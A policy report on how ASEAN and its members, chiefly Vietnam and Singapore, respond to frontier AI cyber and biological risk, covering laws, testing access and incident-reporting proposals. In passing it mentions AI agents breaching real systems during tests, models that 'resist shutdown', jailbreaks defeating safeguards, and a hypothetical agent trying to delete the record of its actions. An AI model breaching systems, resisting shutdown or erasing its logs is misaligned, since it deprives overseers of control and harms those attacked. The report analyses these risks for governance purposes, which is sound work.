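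No Southeast Asian member is publicly known. Anthropic did not name most of the first participants, so there could be one, but Singapore's government would probably have known if a large local bank had access in May. In October, Anthropic opened a broader programme that let qualifying security professionals anywhere apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

The region still benefits in some ways despite its exclusion. When Anthropic or one of its partners repairs a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, a bank in Manila can install the repair too. But a published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The bank then has to update its systems before someone exploits the flaw, and Tan warned that the time available to do this was shrinking. The partners also won't check the payment software that the bank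 wrote for itself.

### Evidence in favour of waiting

The best reason to think that ASEAN was right to put off addressing biological weapons is a randomised trial published in February 2026. Researchers gave 153 novices a sequence of laboratory tasks and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages mean that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but there were too few successes to show that it made no difference. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about ten percentage points worse to about seven better, and a seven-point gain would have doubled the success rate. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one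 remains possible.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who need less help with pipetting and more with planning. It tested models that came before Mythos Preview, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Its result may not hold for newer models, since in the cyber tests models went from failing every expert task to completing most of them in about a year. That comparison is limited, though, because a model can practise typing commands by itself but not growing cells.

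The trial is also a useful check on tests that only ask models questions. The *International AI Safety Report* found in early 2025 that models sometimes beat experts at planning biological weapons. But a good written plan is evidently not enough for a beginner to do the physical work.

There is also some evidence for calm about cyberattacks, though less. None of the Southeast Asian accounts from April to October describes an attack in the region that anyone has traced to Mythos Preview. Tan himself saw the model as part of "a continuum rather than a step change", and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar skills and was more widely available. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, called frontier models "a game changer". The two views are closer than they sound, because Yong was comparing frontier models in general with earlier generations, while Tan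 was comparing Mythos Preview with models released around the same time. Either way, attackers now need less time, money and expertise than they did when ASEAN wrote its guide.

Some people distrust the developers' motives. CNA reported suspicions that the leading companies called for caution in September to hold back their competitors, or to cut spending before they sold shares to the public. The warnings in Anthropic's draft prospectus are weak evidence for a similar reason. The company devoted 80 of 261 pages to risks and mentioned models that "resist shutdown", but lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into such documents so that investors cannot complain later. AISI's results and the accounts of the companies that were breached are harder to dismiss, because none of those organisations profits from making the models look dangerous. Foo Siang-tse and Shashi Jayakumar, who work for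 the Singapore technology company NCS, reach much the same conclusion. As Foo and Jayakumar (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI marks a cybersecurity moment Singapore cannot ignore*, argue, the underlying challenge is real even if Anthropic overstated its claims. (Foo runs the company's cybersecurity business, so he has an interest too.)

### Why an importing region might act

The simplest argument for acting is that the risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for supporting an international statement on frontier AI in September. For example, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian database even though Australia did not train the model or run the test.

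A sceptic can answer that hackers have always worked across borders and that banks already know how to defend themselves. Tan described AI-enabled attacks as "an amplification of an existing systemic risk". That is a good reason not to create a new kind of regulation for every new model, but the amplified risk still requires faster repairs, better monitoring and more staff, which is why CSA wrote to the boards. The argument also doesn't apply to pathogens, against which banks and cybersecurity agencies have no routine defence.

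Importers also depend on safeguards that they did not set and cannot inspect. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop its use in cyberattacks. The company and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on monitoring to detect and stop attacks when that happened, so a hospital in Cebu depends on how well Anthropic monitors its customers.

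The same statement shows how little say customers have. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, a US official told Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which it thought was about a minor jailbreak. On the same day, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to look for ways to test frontier models (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026).

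*Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda*, published in the newsletter Asia Tech Review, concluded that Asian countries should not rely on American technology. Southeast Asia has few alternatives of its own, because regional models such as Singapore's Sea-Lion are far less capable. This is a real economic problem, but it is different from catastrophic risk. A bank that loses access to Mythos 5 lacks a tool but has not been attacked with it. If Washington's concern was justified, the shutdown made people in the region safer. A local frontier model would bring its own dangers.

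Dependence matters more for information. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* quotes K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, on what his government and others had asked of the large technology companies: "when some things happen, can we have full transparency immediately?" The dates of the 2026 incidents support his request. Anthropic disclosed its breaches in late July, although the tests went back to April. Had an affected organisation known earlier, it could have used that time to change its passwords and search for stolen data. Developers can fairly reply that they need time to establish what happened, and that a hasty report could be wrong or reveal a flaw before it is fixed. But a confidential warning to the affected government avoids most of that difficulty.

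Open-weight models give importers the most urgent reason to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models lag the frontier by about four months. Tan told Parliament that open models were likely to match Mythos Preview's abilities "within months".

The difference is who controls the model. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse a request, keep a record of it, close the customer's account and tell the police. Once a criminal has the trained parameters on their own server, nobody can do those things, and the criminal can retrain the model to stop refusing. The 2024 guide's advice to question suppliers does not help the victim, who has no contract with the model's supplier.

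A four-month lag from Mythos Preview's announcement would end in early August 2026. An organisation that joined Anthropic's programme in June would have had about two months to find its flaws before criminals could use a model as good, while a bank outside the programme would have had no head start. But the lag is an average, and an open model can match the frontier in general while remaining behind in cyberattacks, or the other way round. A government can therefore use the estimate only as a rough guide to how long it has to prepare.

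The best reply to the argument from open weights is that defenders can use them too. Singapore's government could not get Mythos Preview in May, but any bank in Jakarta can download an open model and search its own code for flaws without permission from Anthropic or the US government. That could matter a great deal in a region largely left out of the restricted programme. Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts unequal access to defensive tools among the risks to the banking system. But the benefit goes to organisations with engineers who can run the model and fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed. Defenders are in a worse position against biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to produce than software updates.

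### Why it might leave the problem to others

Scams and deepfakes already harm people in the region. Malaysia's central bank reported that fraud cases kept rising, mainly because of malicious software that takes over customers' phones and transfers their money. An official with a limited budget can reasonably start by protecting the people who are losing their savings now.

That may not settle the matter, because a rare event can carry as large an expected loss as a common one. Suppose that scams cost a country $1 billion a year and that a failure of its payment systems would cost $50 billion. If the chance of such a failure in a given year were 2%, the expected annual loss would also be $1 billion. At 0.1%, it would be $50 million, and scams would clearly deserve more attention. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost or probability of such a failure, so the calculation cannot show which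 problem is larger.

The two problems also share some remedies. A bank that patches its software quickly is harder to rob and harder to shut down. Staff who handle reports of deepfake fraud could also handle reports of unusual AI behaviour. The overlap does not extend to biological weapons, because guarding against them would take money and expertise that a fraud office does not have.

The shortage of officials is harder to solve. South Korea created a central office for managing software flaws and a channel that sends warnings to 28,000 companies, its armed forces and its intelligence service. Laos or Timor-Leste could not easily do the same. Fong's warning that voluntary guidance falls hardest on those with the least capacity applies to governments too. Working on frontier models leaves officials less time for other work, and many ministries have more pressing work.

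But a government can start with something simpler than a South Korean system. Much of Singapore's work in April and May consisted of reading what Anthropic and AISI had published, deciding what it meant for local companies and writing to them. A country with only a few specialists could translate those letters and send them to its own banks and power companies. It would then hear about known dangers in time to act, though it would not find new ones this way.

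Others already do much of the work of managing these risks, and Southeast Asia benefits without paying for it. AISI tests the models, American companies repair the software, and European law requires developers to assess the risks. An ASEAN laboratory that repeated AISI's simulations would add little. It makes more sense for the region to use the existing results, provided that somebody in each country has the job of doing so.

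Testing and disclosure by outsiders also leave gaps. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, not on the systems that run Indonesia's ports. Developers chose when to tell the public about the July breaches. Some of the danger in 2026 came from the testing itself, when companies let their models out while they were meant to be measuring the risk. An importing region therefore has reason to ask how those companies test their models, even if it never runs such tests itself.

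The remaining objection is that small states cannot change what the laboratories do. Singapore is a good test because it has more influence than its neighbours. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, and its residents use Claude at nearly six times the rate expected from the country's population. Yet the government's October agreement with Anthropic gave Singapore no priority access to new models before their commercial release, according to Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Anthropic did promise to share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". A country with less influence, such as Cambodia, is unlikely to get better terms by acting alone.

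This is a strong argument about power, but it does not weaken the reasons to act. A government that has no influence over Anthropic can still order its power company to repair its systems, prepare its hospitals for an outbreak and decide whom a bank should call when an AI agent attacks it. CSA, for example, did not need permission from anyone in California to write to the boards.

The objection is stronger for measures that do depend on the developers, such as testing a model before its release. If a single small state demanded such testing, the developer might sell its model elsewhere. Several importers making the demand together would have more leverage, but eleven governments with different interests would first have to agree on what to ask for.

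## What member states did on their own: Vietnam's law and Singapore's testing and diplomacy

Vietnam and Singapore acted without waiting for the other nine ASEAN members. Vietnam passed a binding AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia. An early draft included duties for developers of the most capable models, but the final law has none. Singapore looked for ways to test foreign models and joined other governments in calling for controls on them.

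### How Vietnam's law classifies AI

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025, with nearly 91% of 434 lawmakers in favour, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal, VGP, published a full translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

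The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. A high-risk system can cause significant harm to people's lives, health or rights, or to national security. A medium-risk system can confuse or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

The provider, meaning whoever puts a system into use under its own name, decides which risk level applies. If the level is medium or high, the provider must tell the Ministry of Science and Technology before the system goes into use. A high-risk system also has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems need an outside assessor, and providers can assess the rest themselves.

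Decree 142 made this definition of high risk much narrower. The definition alone seems broad enough to cover a model that can hack into a bank. Under the decree, which took effect on 1 May 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*, a system is high-risk only if it is on a list issued by the prime minister. The classification applies to a model only if the model is a component of a particular system. Nam Dương reproduces the relevant article in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Động.

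The list has 46 entries, most of them related to transport (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). It covers education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and the courts (Nguyen, *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*, 2026), but not cybersecurity or biological research. If a hospital builds a listed diagnostic tool on GPT-6 Astra, the provider must have the tool assessed for its medical use. The list would probably not cover a security company that used the same model to find software flaws, the ability that earned Astra its "Critical" rating.

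The law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state wants to build. Under Articles 16 and 18, the state promises to invest in them and in language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages. No article gives developers extra duties because of what their models can do.

Vietnam's law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and intervene, and it bans anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying those controls. The ban applies only to people and organisations, so if an AI system switched off its own monitoring, the authorities would have to show that its provider had designed it badly or had failed to respond.

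### The duties that Vietnam dropped

The bill was very different in October, two months before the vote. That month's draft, Vietnam's National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), gave general-purpose models their own section, with stricter duties for those that posed a "systemic risk". A model could qualify because of its high-impact capabilities, or because its size, computing power or range of uses exceeded a technical threshold that the government would set. A national AI committee chaired by the prime minister could also designate a model as a systemic risk.

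The provider of such a model would have had to evaluate it with standardised methods, test it adversarially, protect it against attack and report serious incidents. It would also have had to notify the authorities before releasing a model that met the capability or technical criterion, though it could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk. The authorities could have ordered changes, suspended the model or banned it from the Vietnamese market. Open-source developers would have been exempt from some general duties unless their models posed a systemic risk.

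*Vietnam's draft AI law*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, described these provisions as "drawing heavily from EU concepts". The draft law therefore shows that an importing country in ASEAN could at least write European-style rules for frontier models.

The draft also had a wider geographical reach than the final law. It applied to AI activities anywhere that affected users or organisations in Vietnam, while the final law covers AI activities "in Viet Nam". Suppose an AI agent being tested in California broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Hanoi. The draft exempted purely internal testing only if it did not affect outsiders, so the developer would have lost the exemption. Under the final law, it is doubtful whether the test would count as an activity in Vietnam.

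The drafters removed the duties in stages. A later draft reduced the obligations for general-purpose models and dropped a registration requirement for foreign providers, but added fines of up to 2% of global revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The final law also omits these fines.

The October draft would have been hard to enforce. The law firm VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations could carry out the assessments even for ordinary high-risk systems (*Vietnam's new AI Decree 142*). Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes much rarer expertise. But Vietnam could, without setting up a laboratory, have required developers to notify it before release and send it their own test results.

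### What foreign suppliers must do

A foreign company that provides a high-risk system in Vietnam must have a legal point of contact there. If the system needs outside certification, the company must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country.

The rules on incidents are broader and do not depend on the level of risk. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Deployers and users must also record and report the incident. An event counts as serious even if it only "poses a risk" of significant harm, including harm to cybersecurity. ASEAN's 2025 guide counts only failures that have caused harm, so Vietnam's law would cover many near misses the guide leaves out.

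However, these duties apply only to those who make, supply or use the system. A hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent does none of these, so it could report the attack only under ordinary cybersecurity rules.

Inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and training data. Providers do not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters in their routine explanations to the authorities. That protection is reasonable, and testers do not always need the parameters. But testing for dangerous capabilities usually requires a version of the model without its normal safeguards, and no article of the law entitles the authorities to one.

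Systems already in use when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026). They can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm. New systems received no grace period, which became the industry's main complaint.

### What market access can obtain

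Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA (2026) argued that the implementing rules were unfinished and that Vietnam still had to build capacity for conformity assessments. It cited grace periods of 18 months in the EU and 12 in South Korea, and warned that uncertainty "could deter market entry".

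The complaint about unfinished rules was fair, but Vietnam's AI law still took effect on 1 March. Dinh (2026), in *Vietnam AI law to take effect amid incomplete guidance, rushed rollout concerns*, reported that some implementing documents were still missing that week and that companies had had little time to comment on others. The list of high-risk systems did not take effect until 15 August, according to the science ministry's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

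If models' cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow about fourteenfold during an eighteen-month moratorium. But the moratorium would have done little to increase frontier risk in Vietnam, because the law has no duties for frontier models to postpone. The main loss would have been the incident reports.

In May, five American business groups wrote to the prime minister. In the letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), they requested 18 to 24 months for new systems to comply and a clear statement that general-purpose AI was not high-risk by default. They also asked Vietnam to remove all the numerical criteria that several ministries had proposed for the high-risk list, including any based on computing power.

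They were right that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. They suggested judging systems by autonomy, adaptability and influence instead, which sounds like an argument for capability thresholds. But they also wanted a general-purpose model to count as high-risk only when someone designed and deployed it for a listed purpose. Under that rule, a model could become much better at hacking without its developer taking on any new duties in Vietnam.

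The groups also reminded the prime minister that Vietnam and the United States were negotiating a trade agreement, and warned that burdensome AI rules could cause "avoidable friction". Vietnam can restrict American developers' access to its market, but it also wants to sell to the United States.

Refusing access is also less useful against frontier risk than against ordinary faults. If Vietnam bans a loan-scoring program that discriminates against farmers, the program stops harming Vietnamese farmers. Banning Astra would reduce the developer's sales, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a bank in Hanoi, and the bank would have lost a tool for finding its own security flaws.

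So a country like Vietnam is most likely to succeed when it asks for something that takes the developer little extra work. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice already write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, and they could easily send Hanoi a version of these documents. Delaying a worldwide release so that Vietnam could run its own tests would be a much greater burden, and a developer might prefer to launch there later or not at all. Vietnam also can't use market access as leverage over a developer that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in the country.

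A more promising approach is to regulate AI companies' customers. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, points out that a regulator may struggle to enforce rules against a foreign company but can easily enforce them against the local bank or hospital that chose its model. He proposes that such institutions obtain the supplier's test results and list of known weaknesses, then test the model themselves in their own language. Their contracts should require the supplier to give notice of updates and report incidents promptly, and should allow the institution to suspend use. If the supplier refuses to disclose enough, the institution can test the model more, limit its use, or choose not to rely on it.

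Singapore already supervises its banks in a similar way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published good practices for managing AI after reviewing selected banks in 2024. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it can consider them in inspections and scrutinize the bank more closely.

Kashyap is mainly concerned with bad decisions about loans and medical care. The same contracts could also require suppliers to share the results of dangerous-capability tests, which would turn the 2024 guide's voluntary advice on questioning suppliers into something a regulator expects. One bank has little bargaining power against OpenAI, so the regulator would do better to write standard terms for the whole sector. Even then, the bank would learn about the danger but could not reduce it at its source.

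### Singapore's search for access

Singapore has tried to gain influence over developers by helping them test their models. Its AI Safety Institute helps develop evaluation tools and common best practices, according to CNA. In September, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, welcomed an OpenAI article on safety standards that highlighted the institute. She argued that safety capabilities had to advance along with AI. The institute's ability to keep up depends heavily on which models developers let it examine, and when.

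On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. Lee describes it as an attempt to find ways to access frontier models for safety and security testing. IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages, and to share information on good practice and governance.

The agreement is limited because Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not a leading frontier developer. IMDA acknowledged this limitation but replied that Microsoft has its own model, MAI, and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud platform, Azure AI Foundry.

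That reply only partly solves the problem. Microsoft can give Singapore any access it likes to its own MAI models, including before release. For another company's model, it can presumably offer only the access the developer allows, and most customers get only the released version with its safeguards on. With that version, Singapore could check whether the model refuses a request in Malay, but could not test it before release or without its safeguards.

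Microsoft has signed similar agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, but the British and American governments have also tested Anthropic's safeguards directly. Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic did not include priority access to new models.

IMDA supports early access for selected partners because it lets them "strengthen defences against AI-enabled exploitation". To become one of those partners, Singapore needs to offer developers something useful. Tests in the region's languages are a good candidate, since a Californian company would struggle to do them well. Offering such tests is less confrontational than threatening to close the market, and it might get Singapore better information. But the developer still decides what to share, and an agreement to cooperate on testing does not let Singapore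 stop a release if the results are bad.

### The September statement

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed a joint statement on frontier AI that the leaders of Norway and Finland initiated after the July breaches. The signatories issued it on 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly.

The leaders called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They said qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together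 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement is far more specific about frontier risk than anything in ASEAN's guides. But it is not binding, so testing will become mandatory only where governments pass laws. The EU, which signed, already has such a law. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, had not signed at launch.

The release of Astra shows how hard it would be to convene governments in time. An institution that waited for OpenAI to confirm the "Critical" rating would have had two days before the release, while one that acted on the company's first warning would have had 27 days. Either way, the institution would have depended on OpenAI to apply its own threshold honestly, which is why the leaders' request for verification matters.

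At launch, the signatories were 20 countries and the EU. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country among them, but its list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore was the only ASEAN signatory. The statement remained open to others, and by late October the number of countries had risen to 22, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

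### Wong's proposal for sharing incidents

When the signatories' leaders met online on 28 October, Wong proposed that interested countries put one part of the statement into practice by starting a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents. It would borrow from international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes.

Wong reasoned that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses use the models too. Users sometimes see a failure that reveals a serious risk but harms nobody. Existing rules may not require anyone to report it, so only one organisation learns from it.

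The participants would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share about each, then work out how to collect reports and exchange them securely. After a trial, they would review what had worked and what had been difficult before considering a wider framework. Wong suggested letting small groups of countries from different regions lead such projects, so the pilot would not need all the signatories to agree.

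For example, suppose a bank in Singapore uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent tries to delete the record of its actions. A backup preserves the record, and no customer loses anything. The bank reports the model's name and version, the agent's task and what it tried to do. Singapore removes the bank's name and passes the report on. Norway can then ask its banks whether they have seen the same behaviour. Two similar reports would be a much stronger reason to question the developer than one.

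On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment in its models. Its categories include new ways of acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. If governments used similar categories, they could compare what users saw with what the developer had disclosed.

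The slow disclosure of the breaches in 2026 supports Wong's case. With a confidential exchange, other governments could have learned about the breach in Australia much sooner, provided someone there knew what had happened and reported it.

That condition is the main weakness of the proposal. A bank may keep quiet because it fears bad publicity, a fine or a lawsuit, so the participants will have to decide how far to protect those who report. Another limit is that users can describe what an agent did on their own network but usually not why, and they will never see a failure inside a developer's laboratory. The pilot would therefore complement developers' own reports without replacing them.

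It would still suit countries that import AI well, because they have many users and few developers and could take part without building a laboratory or asking a company for early access. Vietnam has not been publicly named as a participant, but it would have reports to contribute, since its law already requires them for events that pose a risk of serious harm.

### How the measures score

The table applies the six questions to Vietnam's law, the draft it replaced and the September statement.

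| Question | October 2025 draft | Vietnam's law | September statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the hazards? | No | No | Yes: AI outside human control |
| Does it say which models it covers, by capability or compute? | Yes: a threshold for the government to set | No | Partly: it mentions thresholds but does not define them |
| Does it ask for pre-deployment evaluation? | Partly: adversarial testing, though not expressly before release | No | Yes |
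| Does it tie thresholds to actions? | Yes: testing and notice before release | No | Partly: governments would meet |
| Does it send incident reports to a body that can act? | Yes | Yes | Partly: shared reporting, with no named recipient |
| Does it give a body the means to check developers' claims? | Partly: the state could order a reassessment | Partly: inspections, but no right to a model without safeguards | Partly: independent evaluators with enough access |

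Vietnam's law does better than either ASEAN guide on incident reports and outside checks, even though its drafters were mostly concerned with ordinary uses of AI. It gets a "no" on pre-deployment evaluation because the assessment that high-risk systems must pass before use covers requirements for particular uses, such as data quality and human oversight, but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

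Singapore's agreement with Microsoft rates a "partly" on evaluation because the two will develop safety tests but depend on other companies for most frontier models. Wong's pilot addresses only the fifth question, and would rate a "yes" if the governments receiving the reports were prepared to act on them.

### Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines

Malaysia and Indonesia are still preparing their general rules on AI. Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament on 5 October that he would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027 to complement existing sectoral laws, according to Kashyap. As of September, Indonesia's president had not yet signed two draft presidential regulations, one containing a national AI roadmap and the other on ethics. Indonesia's banking regulator has issued guidance on AI governance.

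The Malaysian bill matters most for frontier risk because developers have reportedly trained large models in the country's data centres. Its drafters could start from Vietnam's abandoned articles. If the bill required developers to notify the government before releasing a model, officials could use the data centre disclosures Malaysia is already planning to compare what a developer reported with the computing power it had rented.

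Thailand's September warning to organisations about Astra contained no requests to the developer. None of these four countries was among the first signatories of the September statement. This was a change for Indonesia and the Philippines, which had joined Singapore in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

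## ASEAN's own steps, from the AI Safety Network to the Manila summit

On 26 October 2025, nine months after ASEAN published the 2025 guide, its leaders created the ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI Safe). The network is the obvious candidate to take up the risks that the guide left "for future consideration". How much it can do depends on the tasks and resources that governments give it.

### What the leaders set up

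The leaders adopted AI Safe's founding declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur. Its opening lines express an interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). According to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, AI Safe is to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring together experts from different fields, and help governments develop national and regional safeguards. Companies, universities and civil society groups can take part. The network is voluntary, and its outputs do not bind member states.

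CADE's summary lists the risks as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm, and uneven technical capacity among the members. It does not mention frontier models, pre-deployment evaluation or capability thresholds. The declaration itself may still cover them, but their absence from the summary suggests that they were not the main subject.

AI Safe supports two older bodies. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting works under the digital ministers, and the Working Group on AI Governance wrote the 2025 guide. According to IMDA, which chairs the working group, ministers expanded the group's role in January 2025 to cover all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, including safety, standards and regulation. Its tasks include monitoring new developments in AI. This is the closest ASEAN has come to assigning anyone to track the hazards on page 17 of the guide, but the task has no deadline and does not mention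 those hazards.

This arrangement would make any response slow. If AI Safe's staff concluded that a new model was dangerous, they would presumably tell the working group and the senior officials, who would tell the ministers. The ministers meet about once a year, so a recommendation to governments could come long after the model's release.

The staff would at least have a text to start from. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement by the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, lists the 2025 guide among the documents that will guide AI Safe's work. An official who wanted to study biological weapons or loss of control could cite page 17 of that guide. But the list also includes the 2024 guide and the Responsible AI Roadmap, which do not cover these risks. In *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN's Secretary-General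 stressed the Roadmap and presented the network as a step towards carrying it out.

### Hanoi and the secretariat

Malaysia proposed AI Safe and did most of the early work, including a feasibility study and consultations with the other members. The leaders left the digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that December that Malaysia would open a headquarters in early 2026, once ministers had approved the proposal. A secretariat would run the network, and a Governing Council of senior officials would set its direction.

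The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Their joint statement (ASEAN, 2026) reported a strong commitment to "operationalise the Network" alongside the working group. The statement does not mention Malaysia's proposal, the Governing Council, staff or a budget. It does mention that the World Bank will collaborate with AI Safe as part of a wider work plan for the year. The ministers also endorsed 17 digital projects without naming them, so these could include some funding for the network.

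A second ministerial document, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), describes AI Safe's work in more detail. The network is a "supporting mechanism" for cooperation led by the working group. That cooperation includes sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses, and setting up sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). The declaration mentions "emerging AI opportunities and risks" but not frontier models, evaluations or thresholds.

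After the meeting, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. He said it would help members build skills, prepare regulators and develop safeguards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). He also said the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Endorsing the declaration is not the same as approving a plan for running the network.

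It is therefore unclear whether AI Safe has started work. The January announcements give a city but no opening date, number of staff, budget or work plan. A small office could have opened since then without attracting attention. But these documents list no contact for a government that wants to warn AI Safe about a model.

### What AI Safe would need to examine a model

One of the easiest useful tests would be to ask a released model, in Khmer or Javanese, for help making a nerve agent.

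The computing would cost very little. If AI Safe put 1,000 questions to the model in each of ten languages, and each question and its answer together took 2,000 tokens, the test would use 20 million tokens. That would cost between $500 and $2,500 at the prices Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview. Most of the work would be reading the answers. At five minutes each, 10,000 answers would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and having a second reader check the results would double the hours.

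Even this test would need the developer's cooperation. An account that asked about nerve agents thousands of times would look like a terrorist's, and the developer's monitoring system might close it. AI Safe would also want to agree in advance on how to report a serious failure and how long the developer would have to fix it before anyone published the result.

AI Safe would need a special version of the model from the developer to test it before release or without its safeguards. It has no known power to demand one, but a developer might still provide it voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies heavily on developers' cooperation, but it has tested models for years and can offer developers findings they value. AI Safe would first have to show that it could produce such findings too.

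The American government could also stop a test that the developer was happy with, by repeating its June order that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

The next requirement is secure computing. When a tester asks a model to attack a simulated network, the model must not be able to reach a real one. A new, inexperienced laboratory could easily repeat Anthropic's mistake of leaving an internet connection open. To test an open-weight model, AI Safe would also need chips to run it on. It could rent them in Johor, a few hours' drive from its secretariat, and would need only a tiny fraction of what developers use for training.

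Specialist staff would be harder to find. A Khmer speaker can tell whether a model refused a question about nerve agents, but if the model answered, AI Safe would need a chemist to judge whether the instructions would work, and probably a translator it trusted to handle them. People who can test cyber capabilities could earn far more at a bank. Member states could lend staff to the network, but the countries with the fewest specialists would have none to spare.

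Finally, someone has to receive the findings and be able to act on them. ASEAN already has a suitable channel for software flaws. Its Regional CERT, a network of national computer emergency response teams, has connected every member state to a platform for sharing information about threats and attacks, according to the ministers' joint statement. A finding about pathogens would have to go to health ministries and laboratories, but AI Safe supports officials from digital ministries, who run neither.

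AI Safe's mandate includes coordinating research, so it would easily cover the language test, a regional list of qualified testers or a shared set of questions. Attack simulations and tests of unreleased models would need agreements, equipment and staff that none of the published plans mention.

### AI Safe on the six questions

The published accounts of the declaration and the documents from Hanoi give six "no" answers.

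| Question | Answer | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the hazards? | No | Misinformation, fraud and cross-border harm |
| Does it say which models it covers, by capability or compute? | No | None |
| Does it ask for pre-deployment evaluation? | No | Coordinated research |
| Does it tie thresholds to actions? | No | Support for national and regional safeguards |
| Does it send incident reports to a body that can act? | No | Shared knowledge |
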